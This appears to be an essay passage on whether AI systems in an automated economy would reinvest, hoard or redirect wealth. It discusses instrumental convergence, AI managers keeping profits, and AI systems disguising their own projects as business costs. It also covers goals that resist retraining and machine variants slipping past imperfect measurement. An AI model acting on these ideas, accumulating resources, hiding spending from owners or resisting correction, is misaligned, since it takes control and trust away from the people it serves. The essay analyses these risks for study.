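Trammell and Patel write that "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed." If so, a low consumption share would only mean that people were postponing consumption. The claim can hold even for extreme savers. The second group consumes 1% of its wealth a year, but its consumption grows by 19% a year forever. Discounted at the 20% return, all its future consumption is worth as much as its wealth today.

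But most of it is very far off. If each group divided its present wealth into funds, one for each future year of consumption, the first group would need half its wealth for the next 8 years. The second would need half for the next 83 years and the other half for all the years after that.

The longer owners wait to spend, the more can go wrong. If owners lost control of their wealth after 50 years, the first group would miss out on only about 1% of what its present wealth could have bought, and the second about two-thirds.

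Falling returns would lead some owners to consume sooner. With h at 1, the consumption share in the growth model rises from 7% to 20% if A falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Owners might therefore consume very little only during a building boom, then spend more on homes, clinics and holidays once good sites and cheap energy ran out.

Reinvested income might also never lead to consumption. Owners may build computing capacity for customers who do not exist, and that capacity cannot be saved for a later generation because chips lose their value within a few years. Founders may set up trusts that reinvest forever. Owners may also want larger fortunes than their rivals, so none of them has a reason to stop reinvesting first.

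Some investment satisfies its owner without leading to consumption. Mowshowitz argues that much investment is a form of consumption. For example, a billionaire might fund a Mars rocket out of love for space travel. A human would be directing that spending, although national accounts would record the rocket as investment.

An observer looking only at purchases could not tell a family saving for its great-grandchildren from a trust that will never pay anyone. The trust's rules would be more informative, especially whether any living person has the right to withdraw the money.

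## Why AI systems with goals might spend on compute

A family may stop saving when its members grow old or want to enjoy their money. An AI system has no old age to plan for and no appetite to satisfy. Whether it would still save, and what it would buy, depends on its goals. Nobody knows what goals advanced AI systems will have, but some researchers think that systems with very different goals would buy the same things.

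### The same purchases for different goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that a goal-seeking system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Two of these drives are to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

His standard example is a robot whose only aim is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would help it play better, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Winning is the robot's final goal, and computing power and money are instrumental goals. A robot whose goal was to cure diseases or catalogue beetles would also have a use for both.

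Omohundro (2013) also argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system benefits from acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and can stop others from taking them. Finding a better algorithm uses resources once but saves computing for the rest of the system's life, so the system has reason to look for one soon. To protect itself, the system would keep copies of its data in several places and pay for security. It would divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each use helped its goal equally. The chess robot would therefore stop buying chess books once another server would improve its play more.

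By this argument, AI systems with goals would buy things such as computing power, energy, research, spare data centres and security, but not food, clothing or holidays. The argument therefore bears on who the customers of an automated economy would be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "instrumental convergence". He defined it as the claim that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them (quoted by the critic Thorstad in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). Benson-Tilsen and Soares later set out to put the argument into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

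### From resources to money

Money fits the argument unusually well because it can buy almost any other resource. Suppose an AI system controls a million dollars and wants to map as many galaxies as possible within 30 years. It could start mapping now or invest first. At a return of 20% a year, a dollar invested for 30 years grows to about 237 dollars.

Human savers face the same return, but they need to eat in the meantime, and they get less from each extra unit of consumption as they grow richer. The mapping system has neither problem. If the millionth galaxy counts for as much as the first, the system's h in the earlier growth model is zero, and if it doesn't mind waiting, its impatience is zero too. Its best plan is then to reinvest everything until just enough time remains to spend the money on mapping. Without a deadline, waiting another year would always be better, so it would never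 start mapping.

This is a better argument for saving than for buying compute in particular. Until it spends on its goal, the system should own whatever earns the highest return. If hospitals paid better than data centres, it would build hospitals, and patients would benefit for as long as it kept saving. An AI investor whose paying customers are people has to please them just as a human investor does. Its money stops benefiting people when it spends on its own goal, or when most of its customers are other AI systems spending on theirs.

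Compute is still a likely purchase at both stages. In an economy where AI systems do most of the work, the chips they run on could easily be the best investment available. Many final goals, such as making galaxy maps, would also need a lot of computing.

### What the argument needs

An AI system would behave like this only if it had a goal that lasted for years, cared about distant results and controlled money.

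Many uses of AI today fail the first two tests. Suppose someone gives an assistant $1,000 to book a flight by next Friday. Investing the money for a week at 20% a year would earn about $3.50, and the assistant has no use for a server once it has booked the flight. A system that runs for decades might not save either if it values later results much less. If it values a result next year half as much as the same result today, a dollar that grows to $1.20 by next year is worth only 60 cents to it now.

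A goal also has to survive retraining and replacement, and developers release new models every few months. Omohundro expects advanced systems to resist changes to their goals. If someone altered a chess robot to enjoy checkers as well, it would play less chess, which would be a loss judged by its original goal.

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that slightly wrong goals would last long, because companies could set millions of very capable AI systems to work on correcting them for years. If those systems were reasonably well behaved, they would make progress, and each generation would have better goals than the last. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI systems deliberately seeking power. Davidson allows for a case in between, in which the systems hide nothing but have no motivation to help, and the problem persists.

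Control of money is mostly a legal matter, and the law may allow software more control than it seems to. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) describes how an American limited liability company could end up with no members (owners). The members write an operating agreement that gives legal effect to a piece of software's decisions, and then they all leave. While any members remain, they can amend the agreement, so the software is not fully in control. The post argues that in many states the company could continue after the last member left.

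People might also let AI systems spend. In one scenario Davidson sketches, the public comes to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own preferences some of the time. If an AI system wants to make paperclips, people don't feel it is their place to judge.

The argument changes if a system's real aim is to serve its owner. Such a system might still buy enormous amounts of computing, but only because the owner's purposes required it, and it would sell the servers if the owner preferred a house. The owner's patience, rather than the system's, would determine how much it reinvested.

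### Useful things that agents do not pursue

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad separates three claims: that certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them so far that humanity permanently lost power. He thinks defenders of instrumental convergence need the third claim but have mostly shown the first.

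The middle claim is enough to support the argument about spending. An AI system that buys servers on the open market with money it controls steals from no one and has no moral scruple to overcome. Thorstad, who hopes to receive a salary every month, grants that most people sometimes pursue money. The objection is therefore much stronger against Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into computers and robs banks, than against a system that runs a profitable company and orders more chips. The objection does suggest that spending would be more mixed than the pure argument implies. For example, a system that wanted galaxy maps but also cared about people's welfare might give some of its money away at once.

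Thorstad also discusses how AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys. In settings with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. An AI system trained to run profitable companies might similarly come to value a growing bank balance for its own sake. It would then have no point at which to stop accumulating money and spend it.

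Thorstad doubts that this would happen to a system with broad training, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what people would approve of, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do over ten years with a bank account that nobody checked.

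Other critics question how much the theory can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in it, but argues that we cannot always say which options would give an agent more power without knowing its final goals. For example, a system that maps galaxies might prefer a dark desert site for telescopes to a data centre, while the chess robot would choose the data centre. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but an AI-run company with 1% of its market is not such an agent.

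In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent with random desires would do. Gallow concludes that we should not give better than even odds that the agent's choices will promote resource acquisition. One reader objected that Gallow's models offer the agent no choice like gathering resources now to use later. If that is right, the result is little evidence about saving, which is exactly such a choice. Developers also don't pick goals at random, and a company that trains an AI system to do business has every reason to reward profit.

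Despite these criticisms, a system with a distant goal and its own money would still have good reason to accumulate resources, which is the core of the spending argument. But the criticisms do show that the theory can establish little about whether developers will build such systems, or how many.

### Would copying leave AI systems with nothing to spend?

Even AI systems with distant goals could buy little for themselves if they had no money left over. Davidson's first fallback argument is that they would have none, because competition among copies would push their pay down to their running costs. Economists call this a Malthusian outcome, after Thomas Malthus, who expected human populations to grow until wages bought only enough to survive.

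This argument prompted the comparison with monkeys in the comments under the essay. The commenter argued that humans could threaten monkeys even if humans multiplied until they were poor. Davidson replied that AI systems would spend all their wages renting the compute they ran on, so their wishes would have little influence on what firms made.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that Davidson's reasoning would also imply that no corporation could ever grow, since competition pushes corporations' revenue down towards their expenses too. But some corporations earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain durable advantages, for example because a large network attracts more users than a small one.

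Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but he thought they might come close, as human wages had for much of history. He then wrote that the Malthusian limit was a strong reason "not to expect that humans will keep more money than AI". This was presumably a slip, since he had been arguing the opposite. Duvenaud, puzzled, replied that he had been trying to argue the same thing, and the exchange ended there.

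Davidson and the first commenter can both be right, as a simple example shows. Suppose an economy makes 1,000 units of goods a year and AI systems do all the work. Firms pay wages to the AI systems, which spend them entirely on renting compute from data-centre operators. The operators buy goods to replace worn-out chips and power equipment. People own the firms and the data centres and spend all the profits on consumption.

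| | Compute used only for paid work | Extra compute for AI systems' own projects |
|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI wages | 800 | 900 |
| Rent that AI systems pay for compute | 800 | 900 |
| AI savings | 0 | 0 |
| Goods used to maintain the hardware | 700 | 800 |
| Profits that people receive and spend | 300 | 200 |

In the middle column, AI systems save nothing and people have all the disposable income, as Davidson says. But keeping the AI systems running takes 70% of the economy's output. A population with no savings can still use most of the resources if it is large enough.

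People do not necessarily lose by this, since much of the hardware may be working for them. But firms would keep adding copies until the last one only covered its own costs. That copy would add nothing to what people can buy, but it would still use land and electricity, and people who own neither might then pay more for both. Duvenaud expects the comparison to become political too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that the resources one person uses might run millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving, and that supporting people could then come to look irresponsible.

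The right-hand column shows what happens if AI systems pass off their own projects as business costs, as the same commenter suggested they might. A system might run its galaxy map on servers bought for the business, hire copies of itself to work on the map, or buy overpriced analysis from another system that shares its interest. Here such projects use up 100 units of goods. The AI systems still report no savings, a tax on their earnings above running costs raises nothing, and people's income falls by a third.

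Davidson's argument is a fairly good reason to think AI systems would not build up wealth from wages, but a poor reason to think they could not direct spending. Competition might stop AI systems from padding their costs, because a firm would switch if it found another system that did the same work for 800. But the firm would need to be able to tell padding from necessary expense.

Duvenaud's point about growth holds even if only a few AI systems are exceptions to the rule of zero savings. If a tenth of the systems had an advantage that earned them 5% a year more than their costs, and they spent the surplus on more copies with the same advantage, their numbers would double about every 14 years while the number of other systems stayed the same. In another thread under the essay, Duvenaud suggested that systems inside the most successful new companies could copy themselves very quickly to exploit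 their position. A commenter replied that people with good AI advisers and the same access could expand just as fast. Davidson agreed and expected the gains to go to those people who could legally invest. That answer is sound as long as the advisers act in the interests of the people they advise.

### Machines that make machines

AI systems might also absorb an economy's resources without wanting anything. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy where small software errors cause this, even though people own all the firms and electricity.

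Each firm in the model runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The total supply of electricity is fixed. A machine can make both consumer goods and new machines. It lasts for one round of production, so the economy needs one replacement for each machine. The machine's software, not the firm, sets the split between goods and machines through a number, h. The machine first makes h new machines, then uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods. It installs its own software on every machine it makes.

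The best software for people has an h of exactly 1. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity and H machines produce a total of 400 × H / (100 + H) units. People get the most consumer goods when there are 100 machines, which produce 100 replacements and 100 consumer goods, or 200 units in total.

Ely and Szentes look for market equilibria, in which supply matches demand for everything and no firm can make a profit by doing something else. They then suppose an error in copying the software gives a few machines a slightly different h, and ask whether the altered machines would spread.

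If buyers can read the software perfectly, the altered machines do not spread. Machines with an h above 1 sell for nothing, so a firm cannot recover the cost of the electricity to run one and leaves it off. Prices protect consumers in this case, as textbook economics would predict.

If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, a machine that makes 1.01 replacements gets as much electricity as any other. Its descendants grow in number by 1% each round, while ordinary machines only replace themselves. The only stable outcome is for machines to make only more machines. In the numerical example, 300 machines would make 300 replacements a round and no consumer goods. Total output would be 50% higher than before.

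The case closest to real life lies between these two. Buyers see a rough measurement of how many new machines each machine has made, and can refuse those with suspicious readings. One might expect a sufficiently accurate measurement to solve the problem. Ely and Szentes prove that in their model it never does unless it is perfect. Even if buyers destroy every machine with a suspicious reading, an altered machine leaves on average

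h × (the chance that its reading looks normal)

surviving copies. Suppose measurements can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with errors less likely the larger they are. Any reading up to 1.1 could then come from an ordinary machine. A machine that makes 1.05 replacements gives a higher reading 12.5% of the time. It leaves about 0.92 surviving copies, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 replacements gives itself away only 0.5% of the time. It leaves about 1.005 copies, and its line spreads.

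In the final state, people still own every firm and all the electricity, so on paper they hold 100% of wealth. But the prices of electricity and machines have fallen to zero, so the owners have no income, and there is nothing for them to buy. Household consumption is zero even though no machine ever had a goal, held property or disobeyed an instruction.

The proof doesn't show how long this would take, and accurate measurement slows it greatly. In the example, the machines that make 1.01 replacements would need about 1,400 rounds to grow from one in a million to one in a thousand. If measurements were ten times as accurate, even the variant best able to escape detection would need about 138,000 rounds. That assumes buyers destroy every suspicious machine. If they were less strict, the growth would be faster.

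The result also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the largest errors are vanishingly rare, so a small deviation almost never produces an impossible reading. If every error up to 0.1 in either direction were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 replacements would produce a reading above 1.1, which is impossible for a machine that makes only one, 5% of the time. Buyers who destroyed every machine with an impossible reading would then wipe out its line.

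Real AI companies also install an approved version of their software on new chips rather than letting each machine copy its own onto the next, so a fault in one data centre does not spread to others. The model fits better where firms let AI systems design or train their successors and judge the results by performance. A small bias that the tests missed could then pass from one generation to the next.

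*The Selfish Machine* argues more broadly against treating AI development as natural selection. People choose which AI systems to keep, and they can look ahead and choose for docility and obedience, much as breeders did with animals, so even a ruthless market might not favour selfish systems. The paper accepts that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could become a grave danger. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* similarly compares AI systems to pets, which have evolved to fit a niche but are also goods that meet a demand.

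Both comparisons assume that buyers can tell what they are getting. A dog's owner soon finds out whether the dog bites. The buyers in Ely and Szentes's model would also prefer the machines that serve people best, and they end up with others only because they can't tell them apart. A company buying from a long chain of automated suppliers might likewise not notice that 1% of its money went on chips nobody needed.

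### What AI systems do with money in experiments

Researchers have begun to test how AI models handle a business, though so far only in simple settings. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, tracking inventory and setting prices. These tasks are easy on any one day, and the researchers wanted to know whether models could keep doing them well over a long period.

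The models often couldn't run the simulated business. Some runs by the two best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, beat the human baseline, but their results varied more than a person's would have, and performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. A model that loses track of its business is making a mistake, not diverting money to aims of its own. Both models are long out of date, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

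*Vending-Bench* notes that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the ability to acquire capital and manage resources. The test measures that ability, but a model could score very well without having any goal that money would help it achieve.

*AutoVend* (2026) sets a larger task, in which a model runs 20 vending machines for 180 days. It starts with 40,000 in cash, empty shelves and no sales history, and can choose from 1,372 products. Each day it receives an observation and can use its tools before ending the day. Its instructions are to maximise net assets, meaning cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock. Warehouse rent, labour, waste, a daily fee and fines for selling expired goods all reduce that total.

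Suppose the model starts with 100 in cash and spends it on 100 drinks at 1 each. It sells 80 of them for 2 each and lets 20 expire. It now has 160 in cash, so its net assets have risen by 60 before rent and other charges. To keep growing, it has to spend much of that money on new stock every month.

This behavior is obedience, though from the outside it could look like Omohundro's drive to acquire resources. The researchers made wealth the goal and gave the model only one way to increase it. The model can buy only what is in the catalogue, so it cannot rent extra computing time or pay for a backup copy of itself. It also cannot be saving for a later purpose, because the run ends on day 180.

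Neither experiment is evidence either way on whether AI systems reinvest for their own ends. A more informative test would give a model more money than it needs for a limited task, then check whether it returns the rest to its owner after finishing or buys computing time the task did not need. One such purchase might be a mistake, but error would be a much less likely explanation if the model kept buying after its owner had asked for the money back, and did so across many tasks.

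## Whether ownership on paper gives control over spending

Someone who asks an AI system to return unspent money expects to get it back because the money is theirs. The argument that human owners will be the main customers also assumes that ownership gives control over money. But several things have to go right before someone who owns part of a company can spend its profits.

Suppose a retired teacher's pension fund owns shares in a company that makes robots. The teacher could remain an owner on paper but lose spending power, or lose control over how it is used. The fund might miss the industries that grow fastest. Managers might keep the profits rather than pay some out to shareholders. The state might stop protecting small shareholders, leaving no court willing and able to enforce the fund's rights. An AI assistant might steer the teacher's shopping to suit somebody else.

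### Owning a piece of everything

Kulveit predicts that people will lose almost all their capital. He bases this mainly on an argument he endorses in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems will know more about them than human investors do.

Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland, and people knew roughly what a field would yield. Factories, mines and railways were riskier but often paid far more, and their owners could expand them much faster. Owning farmland did not give anyone a share in them. Similarly, people who own today's houses, offices and companies might not own whatever produces most of the income in an automated economy.

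Investors usually avoid having to guess which companies will succeed by buying an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of listed companies. But in a technological upheaval, much of the growth comes from companies that are not yet listed or do not yet exist. Even professional investors cannot buy into every start-up, and some start-ups need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

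Index funds miss a growing part of the economy. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel. They calculated this from official data on the value of privately held shares and the assets of non-financial companies, so higher valuations may explain part of the rise. The figure also covers all private firms, not only those working on AI.

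They attribute the trend mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to value. A company that explained its technology to the public would lose some of its advantage. Large investors can pay experts to examine it in private, so they will offer more for the shares. If wealth became very concentrated, companies would have even less reason to list publicly, because small investors would have little money to offer. But AI could reverse the trend by making intangible assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

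Investors who own no private firms would lose out, but they would not be ruined. Suppose listed companies grow by 15% a year and private ones by 25%. Private firms' share of corporate capital would rise from 19% to about half in 17 years. Someone who held a fixed share of every listed company would by then be about 11 times richer, but their share of all corporate wealth would have fallen by nearly two-fifths.

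Most people own few or no shares. In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans held 54% of the listed shares that households owned, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorer half of the population held 1%.

It is less clear that any of this would move wealth from people to AI systems. In the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. A commenter replied that such barriers bind AI systems "at least as strongly". Software, unlike a wealthy person, cannot qualify as an investor in private companies. Duvenaud agreed, except for the few AI systems that work inside the successful companies. Apart from that exception, the reply holds, and private markets mainly shift wealth from small investors to large ones.

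### How fast value could leak to newcomers

Owners' share of wealth might also shrink because they cannot collect everything that their property helps to produce. Suppose people own all the data centres and rent them to ten independent businesses that AI systems run. Before paying rent, five of the businesses would gain 100 units each from using the data centres, and five would gain 150 each. If the owners charge each business 100, all ten rent and the owners collect 1,000. If they charge 150, half the businesses drop out and the owners collect 750. The owners therefore charge 100, which leaves the businesses with 250 of the 1,250 units gained.

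To collect all 1,250 units, the owners would have to charge each business the most it could pay. Feudal landlords came close to doing this because they knew what their land would yield and their tenants were much alike. A landlord who leased a site for a cotton mill knew far less than the mill owner about the mill's likely profits. Data centre owners might know similarly little about the likely profits of businesses run by AI systems.

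Newcomers can then invest what they keep, and their wealth compounds too. In the simplest version of the argument, any leak eventually leaves the original owners with a negligible share. That is correct, but how long this takes depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose total wealth grows by 20% a year, everyone reinvests everything, people start with all the wealth, and a fixed fraction of their yearly return goes to AI systems.

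| Part of people's return that leaks | People's share of wealth after 30 years | Growth in people's wealth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 226-fold |
| 10% | 60% | 143-fold |
| 50% | 7% | 17-fold |

With a leak of 1%, people would still own half of everything after four centuries, but a 50% leak would take them below half in about eight years. The calculation also assumes that nothing flows back, although AI businesses could fail and governments could tax them.

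The leak affects the human share only if AI systems can keep what they gain. If people own the ten businesses that rent the data centres, the 250 units are also human income. The conclusion that people will lose their capital therefore doesn't follow from an argument about investment alone. It also requires that AI systems own businesses, or control them so firmly that the owners have no influence.

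### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Those who doubt that ownership will protect people often point to Europe's landed aristocracy. In the eighteenth century, aristocrats dominated politics and owned much of the land, then the main kind of capital. Industrialisation needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to own the new economy too, but within two centuries they were a minor force in most industrial countries.

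One objection to the comparison with noble families is that many of their descendants are still rich. Another is that families who lost everything often lost it to revolution, conquest or land reform, not poor investment. Defenders answer that people remember the families who kept their wealth and forget the rest.

Swedish records help settle this because they cover both nobles who did well and nobles who did badly. In *The Wealth of the Richest*, Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2017) examined the estates of more than 200 nobles for each of four years between 1750 and 1900. Over that period the nobility's share of private wealth fell from 29% to 5%, partly because nobles became a smaller fraction of the population. The average noble was 60 times as rich as the average Swede in 1750 and still 19 times as rich in 1900.

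The nobles behind that average grew more unequal. By 1900, 40% of nobles were poorer than the average Swede, up from 14% in 1750, while the richest tenth of nobles increased their share of the nobility's wealth from 70% to 82%. The eight richest people in the 1900 sample were all nobles, although the sample deliberately included a far higher share of nobles than the population did.

The Swedish noble families who came out ahead shifted toward land rather than new kinds of capital. Land and other rural property rose from 37% to 69% of the wealth of counts and barons, who went from about three times as rich as untitled nobles to about five times. Growing towns needed food, and land prices rose much faster than consumer prices. Untitled nobles moved into loans and securities, which rose from 23% to 53% of their wealth. The nobility as a whole still lost ground because other people were building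 up wealth faster. By 1900 the bourgeoisie held 57% of total wealth.

The pattern was similar elsewhere. Bengtsson and colleagues cite research showing that nobles' share of private wealth in Paris fell from 30% in 1847 to 15% in 1911. In Belgium, landed property fell from 60% of national wealth in 1846 to 20% in 1913, although nobles remained part of the economic elite.

British aristocrats kept their wealth for longer. A Macmillan history textbook says individual landowners "suffered little in material terms" from the Industrial Revolution, though they declined as a class. Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, studied about 3,000 estates that hereditary peers left at death. They found that peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War and did not follow the price of farmland, which suggests that many peers had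 moved money out of land long before. In today's money, peers' average wealth then fell from more than £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*.

This was part of a wider fall in wealth inequality. The richest 1% of people in England saw their share of wealth fall from 73% in 1892 to 20% in 1992, according to Cummins, an economic historian. Taxes probably contributed. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40% in 1920, and Bond and Morton found that peers who inherited their titles after that date left much less wealth when they died. Some of the missing wealth may have gone into trusts and gifts that are not in the records.

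The British evidence has gaps that matter for the comparison. The records start in 1858, when the first industrial fortunes were already old, and Bond and Morton left out land tied up in family settlements, which included many of the great estates. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) also found that peerages given to very rich businessmen hid the decline of older families between the wars.

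The history supports the claim that a group can go from owning most of an economy's capital to owning little of it, even while some of its members grow richer. It is weaker evidence that aristocrats failed because they could not invest in the new economy, because the biggest landowners in Sweden prospered from land, and the sharpest losses in Britain came with war and taxation.

The comparison also lacks the feature that would matter most in an AI economy, which is that wealth could move away from people altogether. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people, who could own factories, leave them to their children and buy country houses, so the human share of wealth stayed at 100% throughout.

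### Profits that managers keep

Owning the right company doesn't help someone buy groceries if the company never pays anything out. Economists have studied this problem for decades because managers often prefer to keep profits. In the classic account, *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns more than its investors could get elsewhere. Shareholders would be better off receiving that cash.

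Managers have their own reasons to spend a company's cash on growth. A bigger company gives them more power, usually higher pay, and more senior posts to promote their staff into. Funding expansion from the company's own cash also means they don't have to explain to lenders or new investors what the money is for.

The American oil industry was Jensen's main example. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the end of the decade, which brought oil companies huge amounts of cash. Consumption then fell, and the industry needed to shrink. Instead, the companies kept exploring, although what they found was worth only an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office-equipment maker.

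An AI manager could cause much larger losses without stealing anything. Suppose its company earns 100 units, and its owners could earn 20% a year by investing elsewhere. The company needs 60 units to fund all its projects that would earn more than 20%, which leaves 40 as free cash flow. The AI manager spends the 40 on a data centre that earns 5%, or 2 units a year. If that income lasts for ever, it is worth 10 units to the owners, because 10 units invested elsewhere would also earn them 2 a year. They have lost the other 30, but the accounts would still show a profitable company with growing assets.

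An AI manager would lack some of the motives Jensen describes, since it needs no salary and has no colleagues to promote. It could therefore be a better steward than a human executive. But developers may train AI managers to make companies grow, and one that learned to value growth for its own sake would keep the cash for much the same reason oil executives did.

The standard remedies would work less well on some AI managers than on others. Jensen prefers debt. Managers can cut a dividend, but if they miss an interest payment, lenders can take the company to court. Debt therefore limits a manager's spending regardless of what the manager wants. Investors in the 1980s seemed to value that limit. Share prices rose by 21.9% over two days in the type of deal with the largest effect, in which companies gave shareholders debt in exchange for ordinary shares, though tax savings may explain some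 of the gains.

Takeovers are the other main remedy. A bidder who sees that a company is wasting cash can buy it, replace the managers and pay out the money. Three oil mergers brought shareholders more than $17 billion, according to Jensen, and the threat of a takeover made some other companies change course. But a bidder must be able to recognise waste, which would be hard if people could no longer follow what the company did. Replacing the manager would also achieve little if every available AI manager were a copy of the same system.

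*Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) finds that mature companies now paying out cash to shareholders dominate the public stock markets. This may be partly because investors learned from the 1980s. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) credits Jensen's ideas with making American corporate governance more efficient. This shows that owners can discipline managers who know the business better than they do. But those managers were people, and other people could understand their decisions and do their jobs.

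Fast growth would also postpone conflict between owners and managers over payouts. Jensen notes that debt matters less as a check on managers in companies with many profitable projects and no spare cash. If robots and data centres earned 25% a year, most owners would want companies to reinvest, and managers would do so whether or not they obeyed owners. Owners would learn whether they had control only when returns fell or when they asked for their money.

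### Claims that depend on the state

An owner whose company refuses to pay can go to court, but then depends on judges, officials and, as a last resort, police. A share is usually just an entry in an electronic register, and it has value because the state will act against anyone who ignores it.

In the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argued that people in rich countries take the protection of property for granted, and that an economy without wages would depend on it more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answered that wages limit the harm from losing property. A worker who loses their savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. In an automated economy, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

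Kulveit also doubts that states would keep their present reasons to protect people. States now need people to work, to fight, to think for them as officials and to choose the government as voters. He expects all these needs to weaken at about the same time.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They accept that an elite with robot soldiers could suppress a revolution more easily, but argue that people can have power because they can cause destruction, not only because they are needed for production. They think people might keep enough of this destructive power to demand a say in how the state shares out resources. Kulveit replies that such violence threatens people more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A government would also have a reason to control its population more tightly if people could cause mass destruction. This seems the stronger argument, at least for a state that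 no longer needs its citizens' work.

The British monarchy shows how a title can outlast the power that once came with it. Customs officers have collected money in the king's name since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in the rates and could spend the revenue. Today the tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in the rates or the spending. Kulveit suggests that companies and governments might likewise keep collecting income in people's names after those people have lost control of it.

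A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power through gradual drift. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to those two. This weakens the monarchy as evidence that control can slip away without anyone noticing or resisting, though it is still evidence that ownership in name can survive without control.

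A state might also protect some owners and abandon others. Davidson doubts that the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control, as long as AI systems do what those people want. These rulers would have strong reasons to enforce their own property rights, but much less reason to enforce those of a retired teacher.

### What AI systems may legally own

American lawmakers have begun to explicitly bar AI systems from owning property. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, denying legal personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the law's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. North Dakota and Utah followed, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Oklahoma House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and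 by the end of June bills were pending in five more states.

Denying AI systems legal personhood may not stop a company from holding assets while software makes all its decisions. If American law lets a limited liability company continue after its last human member leaves, the AI system running it would control all the company's assets without owning them.

Some pending bills go further. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. The commentary *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes clauses under which AI systems could not own or control property. Any assets associated with an AI system would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

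That last rule would give every asset a human or corporate owner, but it could be hard to apply. One company often trains an AI system, a second builds a product with it and a third runs it, and the clause could be read to make any of them the owner. The commentary also raises the question of what would happen to a company from another state whose law allowed an AI system to hold such a post. A business that wanted an AI director might incorporate there.

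Laws like these would probably keep the human share of wealth close to 100% on paper. They make the open transfer of capital to AI systems much less likely, which weakens Kulveit's prediction about ownership. They do little about managers who keep profits or owners who cannot tell what a company is doing. A company regulator can check whether a director is human more easily than whether that director does more than approve an AI system's proposals.

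### Deciding what to buy

Even if the teacher's pension arrives in full, the teacher can still lose control over what it pays for, because AI systems may shape what people want. People learn many of their tastes from the culture around them, though economists usually treat tastes as given. Kulveit argues that if AI systems produce most of that culture, they will largely set consumers' preferences.

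Davidson expects consumers to resist AI systems that exploit their weaknesses. He argues that people who let themselves be exploited would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. He also points out that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. Duvenaud is not reassured, because people already own the companies that make clickbait. The shareholders of such a company want clicks, and its AI systems could serve those shareholders faithfully while misleading everybody else.

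Another commenter compared AI systems to the writers of eighteenth-century France. The royal court read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because few writers who flattered the court were as witty. Aristocrats came to believe some of what they read, and some willingly gave up power. The commenter thought people would be better placed than the court was, because if AI can make almost any message entertaining, groups that favour human interests might need only 1% of the resources to produce material as engaging as that of opponents with the other 99%. People could then choose whichever they found more convincing.

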